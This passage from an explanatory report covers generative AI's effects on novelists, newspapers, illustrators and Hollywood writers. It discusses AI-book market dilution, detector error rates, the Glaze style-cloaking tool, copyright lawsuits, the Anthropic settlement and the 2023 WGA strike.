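Amazon's latest announcement didn't mention AI, though Holloway thinks the reason is obvious. Amazon can enforce the limit without having to detect anything. But the limit restricts novelists with large backlists to upload as well as spammers, and very few people can write 104 books a year without a machine. The rival shop Rakuten Kobo is more selective. Its head, Michael Tamblyn, said that it rejected 45 percent of submitted titles, partly so that its staff could spend more time on human authors.

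### What happened to the book market

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on how AI books affect other writers. It covers genre fiction, such as romance, fantasy and thrillers, self-published on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers excluded books that had hardly sold, then drew a random sample of 15,000, balanced by genre and release date, and had usable sales data for 14,419. One of the five biggest publishers supplied daily sales figures up to the end of June 2026.

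The researchers ran the full text of every book through Pangram 3.3, chapter by chapter. As with the NeurIPS papers, a book's score was the percentage of its windows that Pangram flagged, here as anything other than human-written. They sorted the books into three groups by score. The table shows each group's share of the sampled books, sales and revenue, with sales and revenue covering pre-orders and the first 90 days after release.

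| Text flagged as AI | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text. On average, a book with more than 25 percent AI text earned about half as much as one with none. But some did very well, and the most successful earned $643,000 on 80,431 sales in its first year, before Amazon took its cut. Books with more than 25 percent AI text rose from almost none of all sales in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

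AI books also filled more of the top sales ranks, where books are most visible. For each genre and week, Chakrabarty and colleagues ranked the sampled books by Amazon sales rank and kept the top 25. Books with any AI text held almost none of these places at first and about 40 percent by the second quarter of 2026. The rankings cover only the sampled books, while Amazon's own bestseller lists also include older and traditionally published books.

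Most authors who tried AI didn't publish faster afterwards. Researchers could compare the output of 824 authors before and after their first book with more than 25 percent AI text, and 311 of them published faster. Of the 385 who released more such books, 287 published faster. The most prolific published dozens of books a year, which Amazon's new limit would still allow. The limit might have slowed the romance author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year, or about four a week.

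### Did human authors earn less?

In the paper's main comparison, supply grew faster than demand. From the first quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, the total number of released books in the sample grew 38.3-fold, and the number that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold. Quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half.

These figures overstate the flood, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. In the first quarter it included three months of releases, and by early 2026 more than three years of them. Even if the same number of books had come out every quarter, the total would have grown 13-fold. Averaged over the whole period, quarterly releases were about three times those of the first quarter. This is close to an earlier estimate by the economists Reimers and Waldfogel that new book releases had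 almost tripled since 2022. Revenue per selling book would probably have fallen anyway, since old books usually sell less than new ones.

Chakrabarty and colleagues made a fairer comparison by looking at what books earned in their first 90 days after release. In six of eight genres, books released in 2025 earned less on average than those released in 2023. A falling average doesn't necessarily mean that human authors lost anything. If human-written books earn $1,000 each and AI books earn $500, adding one AI book for every human one reduces the average to $750, but the human authors still earn $1,000. So the researchers repeated the comparison using only books with no flagged text. Revenue per book fell in seven of the eight genres and rose 35 percent in the other, which combined fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror.

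Human-written books also held fewer of the top 25 places where AI releases were more common. Books with no flagged text held about 88 percent of those places in the genres and months with the fewest AI releases, and about 63 percent where AI releases were most common. Some of that drop is expected, because any group that makes up less of the catalogue tends to hold fewer top places. The lead of human-written books in both sales and revenue was also about 8 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles were in Kindle Unlimited. Subscribers to that service can borrow any included book, so a cheap new title competes directly with every other one.

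Tuhin Chakrabarty suggested to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, that a little-known author could also lose readers if so many AI books match the same search terms that the author's novel doesn't appear among Amazon's "related books". That's plausible, but the researchers couldn't test it because they couldn't see Amazon's search results or recommendations.

### How far the evidence goes

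The conclusions depend partly on Pangram. The study cites a false-positive rate of 0.04 percent and a false-negative rate of 0.14 percent for version 3.3, measured on 566,745 texts that the developers had held out from training. A novel gives the detector many chances to make a mistake. An 80,000-word book contains roughly 270 windows of 300 words. If the false-positive rate applied to each window independently, the chance of at least one false flag in a fully human novel would be

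$$1 - 0.9996^{270} \approx 10\%$$

A single false flag moves a book from the first group to the second. On these assumptions, entirely human-written books would account for about 7 of the middle group's 17 percentage points. The top group is much less likely to include human novels by mistake, because chance errors would have to affect about 68 windows to put one there. The results also depend little on the 25 percent dividing line. With a 50 percent threshold, AI books would make up 15.0 percent of the sample and earn 7.1 percent of revenue.

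Missed AI text is a bigger problem for the claim about human authors. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram 3.3.2 missed 80 percent of one Meta model's rewrites. A whole novel is easier to detect than an abstract, but some AI books may still be in the group with no flagged text. If the number of these books grew and they sold poorly, the group's average would fall even if no human author earned less.

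Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their results as associations, not proof that AI caused the fall. They argue that a general downturn probably doesn't explain it, because revenue rose in fantasy and horror, where AI arrived latest and spread least. This argument is reasonable but rests on one genre group out of eight, and genres differ in many other ways. Revenue per book also rose in 2024, when AI books were already spreading. The study compares different books from each year rather than following the same authors, so those who published in 2025 may have been less experienced or less well known than those who published in 2023. AI books fairly clearly took a substantial share of sales, but it is much less certain how much of that money would otherwise have gone to human authors.

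### Losing income without being replaced

The study calls this harm market dilution. Cheap books enter a market faster than readers' spending grows, so the average book earns less. AI books can take sales and visibility away from other authors through their numbers alone, even if they aren't as good as the human ones.

Self-published novelists can lose readers to AI books without anyone deciding to replace them. They have no employer or client who could dismiss them, cut their fee or give their assignment to a model, as can happen to a staff writer or a freelancer. They publish the same kind of book as before, and fewer people find it. A union contract can't prevent this because no company has made a decision that the contract could forbid. The people who run the shop can respond by limiting uploads, labelling AI books or changing how they rank titles. Labels might help if readers prefer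 human writing, but Chakrabarty and colleagues had no data on whether the lack of disclosure gave AI books an advantage. They also point out that readers may benefit from more choice and lower prices, so the overall effect on society is unclear.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote in 2025 that dilution could decide whether training AI on copyrighted books counts as fair use, but he found that the authors who sued had supplied no evidence of it. The new study, whose four authors include Jane Ginsburg of Columbia Law School, is meant to help supply that evidence. Copyright law doesn't protect authors from competition as such, so their claim would be that a company copied their books without permission to build a model, and that the model's output then took their sales.

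The researchers therefore also measured how much AI bestsellers resemble existing books. They looked for phrases of at least five words that appeared in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. These phrases covered 45.0 percent of the text in the 50 highest-earning books with more than 25 percent AI text, compared with 37.7 percent in the 50 highest-earning books with no AI text. They covered 19.1 percent of the text in 200 novels that had won or been nominated for literary awards. So popular human fiction also shares a lot of phrasing with other books, and the overlap doesn't show that a model copied any particular book.

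### AI in American newspapers

Newspapers employ writers and might replace them with AI, but readers usually can't tell when a newspaper has used it. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram 2.0 on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers had put online between June and September 2025. The detector labelled 9.1 percent of the articles as containing AI writing, with 5.2 percent labelled AI-generated and 3.9 percent a mixture of human and AI writing.

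False positives can't explain much of this. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, which reports a false-positive rate of about 0.001 percent on news. But even at the higher rate of 0.08 percent that Jabarian and Imas found, fewer than 150 of the roughly 17,000 flags would be false. The "mixed" label is harder to interpret, because you can't tell from it what the journalist used AI for.

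AI text was much more common in some parts of the press than in others.

| Articles from | Share flagged as AI or mixed |
|---|---|
| Papers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Papers with a circulation below 100,000 | 9.3% |
| Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media | Over 15% each |
| Hearst and Nash Holdings | Under 1% each |
| English-language coverage | 8.0% |
| Coverage in other languages, mostly Spanish | 31.0% |

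Weather reports had the highest scores of any topic, followed by science and technology, then health, while stories about war and crime scored much lower. At one large owner, Advance Publications, Pangram flagged 81 percent of weather articles. To check whether machine translation could explain the high figure for other languages, Russell and colleagues translated 300 English articles into 12 languages. Translation usually made Pangram less likely to flag an article, so it probably isn't the main cause.

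The largest papers used AI mostly in their opinion pages. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged 4.5 percent of recent opinion pieces and 0.7 percent of news articles. Many of the flagged opinion pieces were by prominent guests, including senators, chief executives and Nobel Prize winners.

The study can't show how many journalists lost work, because a small paper might use AI either to replace a reporter or to cover the weather in a town where it never had one. It does show that readers are rarely told about AI use. Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles from different parts of the press and found that only 7 disclosed any use of AI. Of 200 news outlets they checked, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it and 2 banned it. They also found that 41 percent of articles labelled AI-generated contained invented claims, making them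 8.2 times as likely to do so as articles labelled human-written.

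## Artists against image generators and the lawsuits over training data

Illustrators organised against generative AI before other creative workers did, because good image generators reached the public a few months before ChatGPT. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which turn a written description into a picture, opened to the public in the summer of 2022. Shan, Cryan and colleagues report in *Glaze* (2023) that by September, people were making 275,000 images a day with Midjourney alone.

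That August, Jason Allen won first prize and $300 in a digital art category at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he had made with Midjourney. Many artists called it cheating, though Allen had named Midjourney on his entry. The judges later said they hadn't known Midjourney was an AI program but would have chosen the picture anyway.

ArtStation, a large portfolio site, let users post AI images without labelling them, and in December 2022 artists protested by flooding the site with anti-AI pictures. Shan and colleagues, who date the start of the protest to November, write that it lasted several weeks, until ArtStation banned the protest pictures. AI developers had also collected training images from ArtStation, so its users were competing with programs trained on their own portfolios.

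Users often put the names of living artists in their prompts. Many paintings by the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski were in the training data with his name attached, so a request for "a painting in the style of Greg Rutkowski" produced a fair imitation. To imitate a less famous artist, a user could download about 20 of the artist's pictures and fine-tune Stable Diffusion on them, which took less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. A Reddit user did this with the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and gave the model away.

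### Consent, style and commissions

Artists had three complaints:

- **Consent:** developers had copied their pictures to train models without asking or paying.
- **Style:** anyone could make new pictures that looked like a particular artist's work.
- **Lost commissions:** clients could use a generator for work they would otherwise have paid an illustrator to do.

If developers paid for every picture they trained on, artists could no longer complain about consent, but clients could still replace them with image generators. An artist's style is also harder to protect in court than a particular picture, because American copyright law covers particular works and not a general manner of drawing. Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt relied on this limit in October 2026 when they asked a court to dismiss a suit over about 104,000 car photographs, arguing partly that the generated images copied only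 a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

Artists' complaints about imitation and lost work overlap. Most independent artists find clients by posting samples online, and imitations can push the originals down in search results. An artist can therefore lose commissions even if no existing client switches to AI.

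Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them artists, about these concerns. Ninety-seven percent of the artists expected AI imitation to make some artists' jobs less secure, and 24 percent believed it had already affected their own. The researchers were surprised by how many objected mainly to the use of their work without permission or payment. One respondent would have had "no problem" with the generators if artists had been asked and paid. The survey reached artists partly through the Concept Art Association, which had raised over $200,000 to fight AI art, so it probably overrepresents people who were already worried.

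### Glaze

Shan and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Chicago, developed Glaze to protect artists' styles until the law could. Before an artist posts a picture, Glaze makes small changes to it, which the researchers call a cloak. People see almost the same picture, but a model that trains on it learns the wrong style.

This is possible because an image generator doesn't compare pictures the way a viewer does. It converts each picture into a list of numbers, called features, that represent its content and style. A change that is barely visible can shift those numbers a lot. Glaze works in four steps:

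1. It chooses a target style that is clearly different from the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's for someone who paints realistic portraits.
2. An image generator redraws the artist's picture in the target style, with the same subject and layout.
3. Glaze searches for a small change to the original that brings its features as close as possible to those of the redrawn version.
4. The artist posts the changed original. The redrawn version is only a guide for the search.

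In symbols, Glaze looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\ \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta| < p$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $\Omega(x,T)$ is the version redrawn in style $T$, $\Phi$ converts a picture into features, and $p$ limits how visible the change may be. Nobody can write down which features make up a style, but redrawing a picture keeps its subject the same, so most of the difference between the two versions is style. Earlier cloaking tools, designed to defeat face recognition, changed all kinds of features at once and didn't protect artwork well.

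To test Glaze, Shan and colleagues fine-tuned models on the work of 13 artists, 4 living and 9 historical. They showed other artists four originals beside four imitations and asked how well the protection had worked. The table shows the share who rated the protection successful or very successful. The imitator used Stable Diffusion in every row except the last, where they used an online imitation service.

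| Pictures the imitator trained on | Rated protection successful |
|---|---|
| No pictures cloaked | 4.6% |
| All pictures cloaked | 93.3% |
| One quarter of pictures cloaked | 87.2% |
| All pictures cloaked, commercial service | Over 92% |

Raters also counted protection as successful when the imitation was simply bad, which is reasonable, since a bad imitation is of little use. They gave the unprotected pictures very low scores, so they weren't just favoring a tool they liked. An automated test produced similar results. A program that sorts art by genre placed only 2 percent of imitations outside the artist's genre without Glaze, compared with 96 percent with it.

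More than 92 percent of the 1,156 artists in the study were willing to post pictures with this amount of change. Nearly a third would have accepted four times as much, enough for anyone to see. People had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times by June 2023, three months after its free release.

Shan and colleagues warned from the beginning that Glaze wasn't a permanent solution. It can't protect pictures that people have already downloaded, so imitators can still use an established artist's older work. Someone might also find a way around the cloak later, and the artist can't update copies that imitators already have.

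Later research has supported the warning. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, tested six other tools of this kind on 300 artworks. At the same strength, a tool protected some artworks well and left others easy to imitate, and artworks that were hard to protect with one tool tended to be hard to protect with the rest. Artists can't see which of their works are well protected, so a good average result may give them a false sense of security. The researchers also found that a determined imitator can remove most of the protection. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of such tools, describes newer methods designed to withstand removal, but imitators can respond to those too. Glaze and its successors make imitation harder for casual users, but artists can't count on them to work for years.

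### Andersen v. Stability AI

The complaint about consent went to court in January 2023, when the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued the companies behind several image generators. It was the first copyright class action against such companies, which means the three sued on behalf of many others in the same position. Ortiz also helped Shan and colleagues develop Glaze.

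The central issue is fair use, an American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider, among other things, what the copier did with the work and whether the copying harmed the market for it. AI companies argue that training uses pictures only to learn general patterns, while the artists say the companies copied their work to build a product that competes with them.

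Nearly four years later, no court has ruled for the artists on this question. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the artists still have copyright claims against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, and claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. On 28 September 2026, Judge William Orrick set a hearing for 29 September 2027, when the case will be more than four and a half years old. At that hearing he will consider whether the case can proceed as a class action and whether he can decide any of it without a trial. Orrick wrote that he didn't expect to allow further delays, but there is no trial date.

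### The settlement with Anthropic

Book authors got money sooner than artists, though over pirated copies of their books rather than AI training. In 2024 the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for training it on their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on copyrighted books was fair use, but that Anthropic had broken the law by acquiring millions of books from pirate websites and keeping them in a permanent library.

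Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and the authors' lawyer called it the largest known copyright recovery. The payment comes to about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Authors or publishers had filed claims for about 91 percent of them. The judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and that the lawyers were getting too much, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

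The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed the week of 23 November 2026 as the expected date for the first payments. These would cover about 70 percent of each award, or roughly $2,100 for a book awarded $3,000, with the rest due after Anthropic's last payment into the fund. If an author and a publisher both have rights in a book, they divide the money.

Anthropic paid because of where it got the books. It had won on training, though many people remember this as the case in which an AI company paid authors for training. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company that obtained its copies lawfully could train on them without paying authors anything further. The settlement also sets no precedent for other judges to follow.

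Judge Vince Chhabria took a different view of training in *Kadrey v. Meta* the same month. He ruled for Meta, but only because the authors hadn't shown that AI books were diluting their market. Both judges confined their decisions to the evidence before them, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains, so authors with better evidence could still win.

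### The rulings of 2026

On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, an AI company that had built a legal search tool using material derived from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. It was the first decision by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a case. The court held that copyright protected 2,243 of these headnotes and that Ross's use of them wasn't fair, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. Ross's intent to compete with Westlaw mattered to the decision.

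Rights holders were pleased. Madigan (2026) made their case in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. An illustrator could argue that image generators are built from artists' work and take their customers, just as Ross used Westlaw's work to build a competing product.

The Third Circuit's ruling may not apply to image generators. The court stressed that Ross's product wasn't generative AI, though Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. Ross's tool also did the same job as Westlaw for the same customers, while an image generator makes many pictures that compete with no particular artist. The ruling also doesn't bind the courts in California,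 where the artists' case and most of the big AI suits are.

In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed a 3D artist's proposed class action accusing Meta of removing copyright information from artwork used for AI training. The artist may file an improved version, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are further along in their own suit against Midjourney. In September a magistrate judge approved a procedure that requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026). These files could show exactly which works Midjourney copied. As of 5 November, American courts still hadn't settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work (Williams, *Where US Courts Stand on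 AI Training*, 2026).

### Payment for past work and the next commission

Even if artists won every lawsuit over training data, illustrators might still lose their jobs. If a publisher that pays an illustrator $1,500 each for 20 book covers a year switches to an image generator, the illustrator loses $30,000 a year. A one-time payment of $3,000 for past work, the amount per book in the Anthropic settlement, would replace about five weeks of that income, and the publisher could keep using the generator.

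Licence fees might make AI more expensive and so discourage some clients from replacing artists. The effect would probably be small, because a developer can spread the cost over a very large number of users. A court could do more by ordering a company to stop offering a model, but the company could then train a new one on licensed or out-of-copyright pictures, and that model could compete for the same commissions.

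The money may also go to someone other than the artist. When an employee draws a character for a film studio, the studio usually owns the copyright. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. could therefore win against Midjourney while using AI to do their own artists' work. In June 2026 a magistrate judge in the case ordered the three studios to hand over some data about their own use of AI, though less than Midjourney had requested, as Law360 reports in *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*.

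Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, see a similar gap between the lawsuits and what creative workers want. Copyright provides the legal grounds, they argue, but workers are really trying to protect their careers. They interviewed 20 artists, writers and programmers about consent, credit and compensation, which campaigners often present as the solution. They concluded that these principles are harder to apply than campaigners suggest and would not address some of the disruption to creative work. Credit is a particular problem in the United States, where most creators have no enforceable legal right to be credited for their work.

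Labor contracts can address replacement more directly than lawsuits over training data. The 2023 Hollywood writers' contract restricted how studios could use AI on scripts but left the legality of training unresolved. Freelance illustrators have a harder time getting such terms because they usually work for many clients and have no union to bargain for them.

### What artists think of generative AI

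*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 99 percent disliked generative AI, 92 percent strongly, and 85 percent never used it in their work. Eighty percent believed they were competing with it, and 75 percent felt it had made their jobs or client base less secure.

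The survey's sample was not random. Jiang, who is also a professional illustrator, recruited 35 of the respondents through trusted artists and flyers at a convention. The other 343 came through posts that artists in Jiang's network shared on social media, and had to prove their profession, for example with a portfolio. Respondents were not paid. The invitation said that the survey was about AI's effects on the workplace, which probably attracted people with a grievance. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to speak for all artists. About two-thirds of the respondents identified as LGBTQ+, which also suggests that the survey spread through particular communities.

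Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) use the figures less carefully in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, citing them as evidence of a "massive rejection" by the artistic community as a whole. The survey shows that strong opposition is common among working artists in these networks, mostly in North America and Europe, but not whether the figure for all professional artists is 99 percent or, say, 70.

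Some studies found much more enthusiasm. Kyi and colleagues describe research by Inie and others in which many creative workers were excited about generative AI because they hoped it would make them more productive, give them ideas and improve their work. Many weren't very worried, because they thought AI couldn't match good human work. They were judging earlier models, though, and may feel differently now. Luccioni and LaCroix also cite research in which AI raised artists' productivity and the value of their art.

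These results can all be true. An artist may become faster with AI and still lose clients to it. People who enjoy experimenting with the tools are also more likely to join a study about using them. The answer also depends on who decides whether an artist uses AI. Many of the artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey who had used it did so because an employer or client pushed them to.

About a third of respondents had bosses or clients who encouraged AI, about a third had bosses or clients who discouraged it, and the rest reported neither. Encouragement came mostly from employers who wanted faster work, while freelancers more often had clients who disliked AI because of copyright, quality or their reputation. A third of respondents said clients or employers now expected work sooner. A few had gained from the backlash, including an illustrator and printer whose customers had become more interested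 in handmade work.

For artists whose clients reject AI, a false accusation can be as damaging as competition from a generator. One illustrator said that art directors immediately blacklist anyone they catch using AI. Another artist had seen people falsely accuse colleagues and now records the process of making most pieces in case anyone asks where they came from.

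## How AI became an issue in the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike

Hollywood screenwriters, unlike most illustrators, have a union contract that covers nearly all the large companies that hire them. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), two allied unions with about 11,500 film and television writers, renegotiates the contract every three years with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). The AMPTP bargains for more than 350 companies, including Disney, Netflix and Amazon. The contract expired on 1 May 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the writers began a 148-day strike the next day.

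The contract, known as the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), sets minimum pay, rules for credit, and residuals, which are payments to writers for reuse of their work, such as reruns. Residuals help support writers between jobs. According to Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024), the highest minimum for an original screenplay was just over $160,000, and a television staff writer earned at least $4,362 a week. Half of television writers earned only the minimum, up from a third in 2013–14, so a loophole in the minimums could cut many writers' pay.

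### What the writers wanted most

Most of the writers' demands concerned streaming. An old network show like *Seinfeld* had 22 episodes a season and provided more than 40 weeks of work, while a season of *Bridgerton* has eight episodes. Some studios had also cut the writers' room, the team that plans and writes a series, from about a dozen people to three or four. Residuals fell too, because a streaming service can keep a show indefinitely without selling it to anyone else.

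When the talks broke down, the WGA (2023) published a two-page summary of its demands and the studios' answers. AI was the last of 15 disputed items. The table shows some of the main ones.

| Issue | WGA demand | AMPTP answer on 1 May |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum pay | Raises of 6, 5 and 5 percent over three years | 4, 3 and 2 percent |
| Size of writers' rooms | At least 8 writers for a 10-episode season | No, and no counter-offer |
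| Length of jobs | At least 3 weeks of work per episode | No, and no counter-offer |
| Streaming residuals | Extra payments for shows with more viewers | No, and no counter-offer |
| AI | Limits on its use for scripts | No, but annual meetings to discuss technology |

The WGA estimated that its demands were worth $429 million a year to writers and that the studios' offer was worth $86 million. The studios thought the guild undervalued their offer. The AMPTP's *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023) also objected to the staffing demand as a "hiring quota," since some shows have a single writer and others need only a small team.

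### How AI got onto the list

A few guild members had worried about AI before ChatGPT. The screenwriter John August, who also runs a small software company, saw a demonstration in 2021 of Sudowrite, a program that rewrites and extends prose. He recalls in *My history with AI* (2023) that in mid-2022 two people showed him screenplay scenes they had generated with an early OpenAI model. The scenes were worse than first-year film students' work, but the pair said they were working with a producer who had signed the guild's contract, so August alerted the guild.

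Deric Hughes, a board member of the guild's western branch, became worried that summer after trying Midjourney. Friends who worked as concept artists told him that they were already losing smaller jobs to such programs. In *Why AI Is the Most Important Issue in the Writers' Strike*, Haddon also quotes Kim Shumway, a member of the guild's AI working group, who said that when *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions in February 2023, it made it clear "that the threat was immediate". But the submissions showed only that people would try to sell machine-written fiction, not that a studio would want it.

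Some of the guild's negotiators thought it was too early for an AI demand when they first discussed one in November 2022. The list of demands the guild published on 27 February had one line on AI, which White (2023) counted among the "slightly unexpected" items in *WGA Sets Its Pattern Of Demands For Looming Contract Talks*. Members approved the list with 98.4 percent of 5,643 votes (Los Angeles Times, *Writers Guild members nearly unanimous in approving bargaining demands*, 2023), but they voted on the whole list, so the result doesn't show how much they cared about AI.

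Talks began on 20 March, and the AI proposal immediately caused confusion. Slashdot's *The Writers Guild of America Would Allow AI In Scriptwriting* quotes a report in *Variety* that an executive could still give a writer an AI-generated script to rewrite. In a Twitter thread on 22 March, the WGA explained that companies could not assign writers AI material to adapt, though they could point to it as research, as they might point to a Wikipedia article. By 1 May the guild was asking for three rules:

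- AI may not write or rewrite literary material, the contract's term for scripts, outlines and similar writing that earns a writer pay and credit.
- AI output may not serve as source material, meaning an existing work, such as a novel, on which a script is based.
- Nobody may train AI on scripts covered by the contract.

Writers could still choose to use AI. The guild wanted to control how companies used AI and what they paid writers, so it did not need a detector.

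### The cheap rewrite

Writers feared that a studio would generate a poor first draft and then hire a writer to fix it for less money and less credit. *ChatGPT is the ‘terrifying’ subtext of the writers’ strike* (Coyle, 2023) gives the example of a draft generated from the prompt "a heist movie set in Beijing". Writers were more afraid of this than of a program writing a finished film, which few expected to happen soon.

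Suppose the draft is so bad that fixing it takes as much work as starting from nothing. The writer's minimum pay would depend on how the contract treated the draft:

- If the draft didn't count at all, the writer would earn the full minimum for an original screenplay, about $160,000 on a high-budget film.
- If it counted as source material, the writer would be adapting an existing work. Pay thresholds in WGA East's *Screen Compensation Guide* imply a 2025 minimum of $147,920 for such a script, compared with $170,655 for an original one, or about 13 percent less.
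- If it counted as an existing script, the writer would earn only the rewrite fee, which Brookings puts at just over a quarter of the original minimum, or a little over $40,000.

The studio could therefore save nearly $120,000 by generating a draft that nobody could film. That is a small part of a large film's budget but most of the writer's fee. The writer could also lose credit and separated rights, which let the author of an original story earn money from some later uses of it.

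In television, the writers' room was at risk. Billy Ray, who wrote *Captain Phillips*, described to Haddon how a streaming company might hire him and two other writers for ten weeks to plan eight episodes. The company would then dismiss the other two, have AI draft the scripts, and ask Ray to rewrite them. He would agree because he wouldn't want to abandon his own show. The other two would have to look for work again, and they would miss the experience of working on a show, which is how junior writers learn to run one. Less money would also go into the guild's pension and health plans.

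In 2023 there was little evidence that studios were doing this. TheWrap reported second-hand stories of a producer and a studio executive who had used AI to create pitches, but a pitch is much less than a script. In 2025 the guild's magazine, *Written By*, reported that the guild had found no evidence of major studios using AI to generate written material. But by then the contract had removed most of the saving from using AI, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that the fear was baseless.

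### Why the studios refused

The studios explained their position on AI in a public statement on 4 May. They said AI raised hard creative and legal questions that needed more discussion. Writers wanted to use it without changing how credit worked, which the studios called complicated because AI material could not be copyrighted. They also said the contract already defined a writer as a person, so AI could not receive a writing credit.

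The last point was true but didn't address the cheap rewrite. A studio can owe a writer only a rewrite fee even when someone outside the contract wrote the first draft. In August, the AMPTP acknowledged that a writer asked to rework a script by a British writer not covered by the contract had less protection than the studios were by then offering for AI drafts.

John August, a guild negotiator, wrote that the studios were not inclined to limit their future use of a new technology. Patric Verrone, another negotiator, told Haddon that the AMPTP's president, Carol Lombardini, had said the studios knew they intended to use it. Both accounts come from the guild's side, but they agree with each other and with Coyle's reporting. *Hollywood screenwriters’ deal hints at future labor battles* (2023) reported that the studios preferred to leave AI until the next contract in 2026. According to Brookings,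 American labour law allowed the studios to refuse to bargain over technology.

The studios' refusal made AI a much bigger issue. David Goodman, who co-chaired the guild's negotiating committee, told Brookings that guild leaders had first seen the AI rules as protection for the future. When the studios rejected them outright, writers began to suspect that the companies already had plans for AI. On the podcast *Scriptnotes* that October, John August said that AI had begun as "a tiny little footnote". Chris Keyser, the other co-chair, called the studios' handling of it "a huge mistake".

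AI was also easier to explain than a residual formula. One picket sign read "ChatGPT doesn't have childhood trauma". Journalists who interviewed John August would stop recording to say they had the same fear about their own jobs. Coyle wrote that no issue in the strike resonated more, which fairly describes the publicity AI received but not the guild's priorities. The writers would very probably have struck over pay and staffing even if the studios had accepted every AI rule, because the two sides were more than $300 million a year apart.

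### From the walkout to the August offer

Members had authorised a strike in April by 9,020 votes to 198, a record margin and turnout, according to the WGA's *Strike Authorization Vote Results* (2023). Late-night talk shows were the first to stop after the walkout on 2 May. The directors' union reached its own deal in early June, with terms on AI that John August considered "really insufficient".

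The actors' talks collapsed on 12 July, and their union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike two days later, partly over digital copies of performers. Writers and actors had not been on strike together since 1960. LMU Magazine reports that the writers had already shut down 80 percent of the industry and that the actors' strike brought it to a standstill.

On 11 August, the 102nd day of the strike, the studios made their first new offer. They published it on 22 August, twenty minutes after a meeting with the guild. The AMPTP (2023) called the AI terms "landmark protections". The table compares these terms with the guild's original demands.

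| WGA demand in May | AMPTP offer in August |
|---|---|
| AI may not write or rewrite literary material | AI text isn't literary material, but a company may still give it to a writer |
| AI output may not be source material | It doesn't count as source material and can't reduce a writer's pay, credit or separated rights |
| No training on covered scripts | No limit on training |

Under the offer, a writer who received a machine-written screenplay would earn the fee for a new screenplay instead of the lower rewrite fee. The studios also agreed to tell writers when a draft came from AI and not to require anyone to use AI. The guild hadn't originally demanded disclosure, but disclosure makes the pay rule much easier to enforce, because a writer who didn't know that a draft came from AI might accept the rewrite fee.

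The guild and the studios exchanged new AI proposals on 16 and 17 August. The WGA's *Negotiations Update 8-24-23* (2023) called the whole package "neither nothing, nor nearly enough". It acknowledged movement on AI but objected that the studios still refused to limit training. In September, the AMPTP (2023) said that the two sides were close on AI and that the guild had not responded when asked what was still missing. The two sides remained further apart on staffing.

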